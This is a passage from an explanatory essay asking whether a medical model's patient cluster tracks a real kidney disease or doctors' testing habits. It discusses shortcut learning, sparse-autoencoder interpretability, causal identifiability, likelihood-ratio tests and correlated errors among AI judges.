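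AlphaZero's success is a poor guide to what a medical model can discover. AlphaZero learned from the effects of millions of its own moves, under rules that were the same in every game. The kidney model had only records of what doctors had already decided to do. In mathematics, as Reynolds notes, a proof can also establish that a pattern will continue without any further observations, but a prediction that the woman's kidneys will fail cannot be proved that way.

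### When would the answer be yes?

Nothing in the evidence rules out a superhuman system's learning a natural kind that people have missed. For group 17 to be one, at least four things would have to be true:

- The pattern contributes to the forecasts, so that switching it off makes them worse.
- A shared process, or properties that favour one another, produces the decline in its members.
- That process also makes the pattern active, by way of the readings in the records. A patient with the scarring would tend to activate the pattern even at a hospital that had never prescribed the drug.
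- The connection between the process and the decline holds up under the changes that matter for the purpose, such as a move to another hospital.

If the decline came only from stopping the drug, group 17 might still count as a kind for someone studying hospital policy, but it would not be the kidney disease the specialist hoped to find.

All of this can be true even if no human understands the concept. Lavoisier could refer to oxygen even though he was wrong about acids, and Mendeleev could predict the properties of gallium without knowing why the periodic law held. AlphaZero won games with its concepts before any grandmaster had studied them. Freiesleben counts a concept as human when at least one person can use it and communicate about it. By that standard, the grandmasters may have turned some of AlphaZero's concepts into human concepts, but this did not improve AlphaZero's moves.

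Even if kinds are relative to a practice, people don't have to understand a category for it to be a good one. They do have to decide what counts as success, and the engineers did this when they chose how to score the forecasts. The engineers didn't have to know which groups of patients the model would form, or what those patients had in common. Understanding the category would still help a doctor judge how far to trust it and when to stop using it.

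## How could anyone check which mechanism it tracks?

A doctor who wants to know when to stop using group 17 has to find out what its forecasts depend on. Accuracy alone doesn't show this, just as near-perfect predictions of orbits did not show that a network used Newton's law. The engineers tested the model on patients from the same hospitals, so she can't tell from its score whether the forecasts depend on scarring or on something else, such as the drug that some of those hospitals stop after three years. In real hospital data, a more common alternative is the way doctors keep records.

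### A disease or a way of keeping records

A patient's file describes what her doctors did as well as what was wrong with her. A doctor may be uneasy about a patient whose kidney tests look stable, because she is pale and tired and her father needed dialysis. The doctor then orders blood tests every month instead of twice a year, some of them at night. If such unease is often justified, frequent testing will predict a decline whatever the tests show. Group 17 could then consist of 900 patients who worried their doctors and whose kidneys failed for a dozen unrelated reasons.

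Either way, a cause keeps the properties together in the data. If group 17 reflects a disease, scarring produces both the early readings and the later decline. If it reflects record-keeping, severe illness of many sorts both leads doctors to test often and ends in kidney failure. The forecasts could be equally accurate, but only a shared disease would give the specialist a reason to expect one drug to help all the members. Forecasts that relied on record-keeping would also probably fail at a hospital that tested everyone twice a year.

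Real records contain plenty of this kind of information. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetics, and found that those with life-threatening illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. The timing of a test is also informative, because hospitals usually collect routine blood samples in the early morning, and a sample from another hour often means that someone was worried. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, the hour at which a doctor orders a test sometimes predicts death better than the result does.

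*Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* (Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues, 2023) describes how this affects algorithms that predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors who suspect sepsis measure the lactate in a patient's blood. Among the emergency patients in the paper's own training data, doctors had ordered no lactate test for 51% of those without sepsis, but for only 1% of those with it. An algorithm can therefore do well by treating a missing test as evidence against sepsis. The designers of one published algorithm replaced each missing value with −9,999, which no patient could have, and reported that filling gaps with extreme values improved performance.

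When a doctor fails to consider sepsis, she orders no lactate test, so the algorithm reports a low risk and reinforces her mistake. Prasad and colleagues cite a review of 107 prediction algorithms, none of which accounted for doctors choosing whom to test.

Testing a model at other hospitals is a better check than testing it on held-back records, but it can still miss a model that relies on something other than the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that networks for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays relied on confounding factors rather than signs of the disease, and appeared accurate until someone tried them at new hospitals. They also warn that good results on outside data are not enough to show that a network relies on signs of the disease. Some shortcuts work almost everywhere. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026)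 mentions networks that recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain used to treat it. Doctors nearly everywhere also test patients more often when they are worried about them, so group 17 could pass this check at fifty hospitals and still be a product of record-keeping.

### Finding a feature and altering it

Engineers can look for evidence inside the model. When it processes a patient's file, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, its *activations*. Say there are 500 of them. If doctors have taken tissue samples from some of the patients, the engineers can check whether the activations contain information about scarring. They look for weights w that make the sum

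w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₀₀a₅₀₀

high for patients with scarring and low for the others, and then try the same weights on new patients. Researchers call this a *probe*. A probe that does well shows that the information is present, but as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, it does not show that the model uses it. A probe also finds only what somebody thought of looking for, which makes it a poor way to discover a concept that has no name.

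A *sparse autoencoder* needs no tissue samples. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each list of activations a as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a fixed list of 500 numbers, and each z measures how strongly that entry is present for a given patient. Training rewards the autoencoder for keeping the sum close to the real activations and penalises it for using many entries, so for any one patient nearly every z is zero. Researchers call the entries *features*. The engineers read the files in which a feature is active and try to describe what these files have in common. They might have noticed group 17 this way if one feature was active for most of the 900 patients and few others.

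Once the engineers have located a feature, they can set it to zero, add more of it, or copy its value from one patient's run into another's, then run the model again. If the forecasts change, the feature affects them. Joshi and colleagues warn against concluding more than that, because the model may have other routes to the same forecast and the feature may mix several things together. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the inner workings of networks and judged that readers could take about half of them to assert more than the methods had shown. Some of these claims may just be loosely worded, for example by using "encodes" out of habit.

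### Do the same features come back?

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers set by a *seed*. If the features it finds belong to the model rather than to the autoencoder, a different seed should lead to the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed. Two autoencoders for a small language model, Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their features, and two for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Many of the features that appeared in only one run had clear descriptions, so a feature that makes sense to a reader may still depend on the seed.

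The size of the dictionary matters too. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six entries, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, because describing a blue square then takes one entry instead of two. In dictionaries for a real language model, they found a feature for Einstein that they could break down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. A single feature for group 17 might likewise combine frequent testing with a slight rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. A smaller dictionary might list the two separately.

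Later results are more encouraging. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2. On average a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. Removing the stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, which often responded to fragments of words. The unstable features were still more than noise, because together they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, as two maps can cover the same field with their grids at different angles.

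The proportion of stable features also depends on how many features the autoencoder can use at once. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable when the autoencoder could use 64 at a time, 56% when it could use 128, and almost none when it could use 256.

The specialist could therefore ask the engineers to repeat their analysis with many seeds and several dictionary sizes. If the group 17 feature kept appearing, it would more likely belong to the model than to the autoencoder. All the figures above come from language models, and those for a model of kidney disease could be quite different. Even a stable feature could reflect record-keeping, because the doctors' habits are in the data on every run.

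### From the file to its causes

If the feature keeps reappearing and switching it off ruins the forecasts, the engineers can next edit the patients' files and see how the feature responds. Suppose they delete half of the blood tests from a file, leave the other results unchanged, and the feature stops activating. Then the model was probably responding to the number of tests, which would suggest that the feature tracks record-keeping.

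The opposite result, in which the feature does not respond to the number of tests and stops activating only when the engineers lower the creatinine values, would be harder to interpret. That would suggest the feature responds to disease, but the values in a file also depend on when doctors take samples. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work showed that the rhythm arose at least partly because hospitals took more samples from sicker patients. Similarly, creatinine might be high in some files because the patients were dehydrated on the day of the test, and worried doctors may be more likely to test on such days.

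Methods that highlight the important part of an input can also mislead. *Mask of Truth* reports experiments on medical images with parts covered up. With photographs of the retina, the networks' accuracy in detecting glaucoma did not reveal that they were using the wrong evidence. A method for explaining their decisions could also point to the correct region even if the network was using the wrong feature within it. An explanation of group 17 might highlight the column of creatinine results when the model was responding to the number of entries in that column.

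Experiments on the model can show that the feature responds to, say, slightly raised creatinine on irregular dates, but not what raised the creatinine or made the dates irregular. Those causes were in the patients' bodies and in the clinic, and altering the network doesn't affect them.

### Which hidden causes can data reveal?

Researchers in *causal representation learning* ask when data determine the hidden causes behind them. They call a hidden cause *identifiable* if it is the same in every account that fits the data, apart from harmless differences such as its name or units. The specialist could compare the group 17 feature with an identifiable cause.

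Ordinary records are usually not enough. As a simple example, let s be the amount of scarring a patient has and c her doctor's level of concern. Suppose they vary independently of each other, along identical bell curves centred on zero, and that the hospital records only two readings:

x₁ = s + c

x₂ = s − c

Two other quantities, s′ = (s + c)/√2 and c′ = (s − c)/√2, also vary independently along the same bell curve. They explain the readings too, because x₁ = √2 × s′ and x₂ = √2 × c′. Both pairs fit the data equally well however many patients the hospital adds, even though s′ is a blend of scarring and concern that corresponds to nothing in the clinic.

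Data from a hospital where doctors treat every patient alike would help. There c is zero for everyone, so both readings equal s and always match. The first account explains the match easily, since only one of its causes has changed. On the other account, s′ and c′ would have had to become equal in every patient. Fixing one hidden cause, as happens to c here, is called a *perfect intervention*.

In reality illness also affects how concerned a doctor is, and when hidden causes influence one another, it can take more interventions to separate them. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes a result for causes that combine by addition, as they do above. One perfect intervention on each hidden cause is enough, and in the worst case researchers need all of them. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) covers much more complicated combinations but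 requires two interventions on each cause. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) requires far fewer interventions under its own assumptions, because each one may change several causes at once. The number grows with the logarithm of the number of causes, so 1,000 causes would need closer to ten interventions than to a thousand.

Hospitals cannot intervene on most of the causes of disease, but differences between hospitals may partly substitute for interventions. *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (2024) uses only observations, drawn from varied settings. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) assumes that the hidden causes change enough between settings and that the way they produce the readings stays the same. Hospitals with different patients and different testing policies might meet the first condition. A new blood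 analyser would violate the second, because the same scarring would produce different readings. More generally, according to *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), changes across settings can identify hidden causes only if researchers can restrict what the changes affect.

None of this separates causes that always vary together. Joshi and colleagues describe a collection of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together, so no method can recover either one alone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise says that, without further assumptions, an autoencoder that learns to reconstruct activations cannot reliably separate two features that are always active together. Even recovering all the causes would not show what each one is. The specialist might learn that two hidden causes lie behind the readings, but someone would have to examine kidney tissue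 to find out which was scarring.

### Properties the model never saw

Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings that look and weigh the same, although one is magnetised. Only a magnet reveals the difference. A tissue sample could serve as a similar test for group 17, because the model's inputs included no tissue samples. If scarring is the mechanism underlying the group, its members should also share other effects of scarring, such as a protein in stored urine samples that nobody had analysed. The six-sign calculation shows how strongly a shared mechanism can raise the chance of each further sign.

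A new property is informative only if the rival explanation doesn't predict it too. Tiredness would be nearly useless, since patients whose doctors are worried about them are often tired whatever is wrong with them. For the same reason, the specialist should compare members of group 17 with other patients who had just as many tests. If 16 of 20 members had scarring and only 3 of 20 comparison patients did, frequent testing could hardly explain the difference.

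Medical researchers already test machine-made groups in this way. *Brain contrastive modeling reveals depression subtypes with distinct treatment response and progression* describes two groups of people with depression that researchers found in brain data. The researchers did not use drug response to form the groups. They then compared how the two groups responded to drugs and reported a difference.

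The evidence from sepsis is less encouraging. SENECA, an American study, used 29 routine measurements to sort patients into four groups, with death rates from 2% to 32%, and raised hopes that doctors could match treatments to groups. *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes* (Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues, 2026) repeated the sorting with 48,246 patient records from Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo, and compared the groups found at each site with those SENECA's definitions would give. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the scores were only 0.32, 0.40 and 0.37.

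Part of the disagreement may come from the method, because Yoon and colleagues always asked for four groups and had to substitute similar measurements for a few of the original ones. Testing habits may also have contributed, since more than half of the patients in SENECA had no value for 12 of the 29 measurements and the researchers had to estimate them. The fourth group still had the highest death rate in both Oslo and Oxford, so a grouping can evidently help predict who will die without marking out a distinct disease.

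Some groups do not even reappear in a second analysis of the same records. *Unsupervised Phenotyping of Atrial Fibrillation Using Variational Autoencoders* describes six groups of patients with an irregular heartbeat. When the researchers refitted their model from scratch, the new groups scored 0.406 for agreement with the original ones on another measure, which runs from about 0 for chance to 1 for identical groups. On the same measure, the groups in *The GRACE Cycle* scored 0.66 for patients with Parkinson's disease and 0.89 for diabetes, and both matched medical labels the researchers had held back. For depression, the groups scored 0.46 and did not match the diagnosis. Three sets of patients are too few to establish a rule, but it would be sensible to check whether group 17 reappears before asking anyone to have a biopsy.

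### Two patients who separate the rivals

The most direct test uses patients with either the disease or the recording practice, but not both. Suppose that group 17 tracks one of the two, and that the pattern fires in 90% of patients where what it tracks is present and 5% where it is absent.

A woman at a rural clinic turns out to have the scarring. Her doctor never suspected it and tested her only twice a year. The pattern fires for her, which has a probability of 90% if it tracks the disease and 5% if it tracks the practice. Her case therefore favours the disease by 18 to 1:

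0.90 / 0.05 = 18

The second patient is a man with healthy kidneys and an anxious doctor, who has tested him every month. The pattern stays silent. Silence has a probability of 95% if the pattern tracks the disease and 10% if it tracks the practice:

0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5

If the two results are independent, the specialist can multiply these ratios to get a combined ratio of 171 to 1 in favour of the disease. Someone who had thought record-keeping ten times as likely as the disease should now think the disease about 17 times as likely as record-keeping.

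By contrast, a patient who has both the scarring and the monthly tests doesn't help distinguish the hypotheses. The pattern has a 90% chance of firing for her on either one, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and even 900 such patients would not change the odds. For the same reason, emeralds found before 2050 cannot distinguish "green" from "grue".

The pattern might instead fire when either the disease or the practice is present, or only when both are, and the two patients help test these hypotheses too. The table applies the same 90% and 5% to all four hypotheses.

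| What the pattern tracks | Chance that it fires for the woman | Chance that it stays silent for the man | Chance of both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease | 90% | 95% | 85.5% |
| The practice | 5% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Either one | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Only both together | 5% | 95% | 4.75% |

The results favour the disease over "either one" by only 9.5 to 1, and over "only both together" by 18 to 1. Another pair of patients with the same results would raise these ratios to about 90 to 1 and 324 to 1.

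These numbers are right only if the researchers have classified the patients correctly. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they misread the woman's file and her doctor had in fact tested her every month. If the pattern tracks the practice, its chance of firing for her is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 13.5%, and her case favours the disease by less than 7 to 1 instead of 18 to 1. Classifying a few patients carefully may therefore be more useful than classifying many quickly.

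Patients like these may be rare, but hospitals could produce more such cases in a trial that tests randomly chosen patients every month whatever their condition. This would break the link between illness and frequent testing. Engineers can also restrict what a model receives. Prasad and colleagues built a sepsis model that used only age, sex and the vital signs that nurses record for nearly everyone on arrival. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it ranked the patient with sepsis higher about 77% of the time. The algorithm that used −9,999 for missing tests did so at least 93% of the time. Doctors' suspicions may explain some of the gap, but the comparison is rough, because the patients differed and blood tests also contain information about the body. If group 17 still appeared in a model that received only tests on a fixed schedule, record-keeping would be a much less likely explanation.

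### What these tests leave open

A ratio of 171 to 1 compares two hypotheses, and both may be false. Perhaps the rural clinic uses the same brand of blood analyser as most of the hospitals that treated the 900 patients, and the man's clinic uses a different one. If the pattern tracked a quirk of that brand, it would have had a 90% chance of firing for the woman and a 95% chance of not firing for the man, the same as if it tracked the disease. Someone who hadn't thought of the analysers would have no reason to discount the result. Testing more varied patients makes such coincidences less likely, but it can't show that every rival hypothesis has been considered.

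Some mechanisms may always occur together. If the scarring always made people look so ill that every doctor tested them monthly, there would be no patient like the woman at the rural clinic. Some researchers might count the doctors' reaction as part of the mechanism, since where a mechanism ends depends partly on people's interests. But a doctor choosing a treatment would still need to know whether to treat the scarring.

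Grue-like mixtures are another difficulty. No test before 1 January could distinguish a pattern that tracked the scarring throughout from one that would switch to tracking the testing practice on that date. Looking inside the model helps a little, because if it receives no dates and nothing from which it could infer them, its pattern cannot switch on 1 January. But the hospitals could still change their analysers that day, and no fact about the network rules that out.

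Mixtures that are less artificial are easier to detect. For example, a model might respond to signs of disease in patients under 80 and to record-keeping in older ones. Researchers can discover this by testing the model on patients of all ages, provided they suspect age might matter.

The mechanism might also be too complex for anyone to follow. If the decline depended on how 20 factors interacted, each of them present or absent, there would be 2²⁰ combinations, or more than a million. The specialist could notice that the forecasts were accurate without understanding them all. But to run the test with the two patients, someone had to establish independently that the woman had the scarring and the man did not. If nobody can describe the mechanism, there may be no tissue sample to take. Researchers could still vary the known rivals one at a time, such as testing habits, drugs and analysers,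 and check that the pattern did not change with them. This would rule out those rivals but would not identify the mechanism.

### Can other AI systems do the checking?

The hospitals might ask other AI systems to examine the evidence that people cannot follow. Several systems that agree seem more trustworthy than one, but only if they don't make the same mistakes.

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. These shared errors also affected grading. A model tended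 to overrate models weaker than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much this reduces the value of a panel. They made ten judges out of five language models by giving each model two different sets of instructions. They then asked every judge to choose the better of two answers, and measured the average correlation ρ between the judges' errors. A panel of n judges then carries about as much information as this number of independent ones:

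n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 10 and ρ = 0.206, the formula gives about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91–93% of the time, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its effective size, from 1.9 to 3.8. The formula measures independent information and does not predict how often the majority is right. The three leading models alone still gave slightly better majority verdicts than the mixed panel.

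Using a different type of system may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with another kind of automated judge and finds that they tend to be wrong in the same places. The cause is unclear, but some of the errors may come from the human markers' unstated conventions. Such errors would not always be mistakes about the work.

Shared errors can greatly weaken the evidence from combined verdicts. Suppose each system's verdict that a patient has the mechanism favours that conclusion by 10 to 1. If three independent systems agreed, their verdicts together would favour it by 1,000 to 1. If the systems always made the same mistakes, the second and third would add nothing, and the figure would stay at 10 to 1. Kim and Hossain and their colleagues studied judgements about text, so their results don't show how much the errors of medical systems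 would overlap. But systems trained on records from similar hospitals, where worried doctors order more tests, could easily all mistake group 17 for a disease.

Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate each judge is and which mistakes the judges share. For group 17, the most useful examples would be patients like the woman who has scarring but few tests and the man who has healthy kidneys but many tests. A hospital can find out what is wrong with such patients only by examining them in ways that do not depend on the records the systems learned from.
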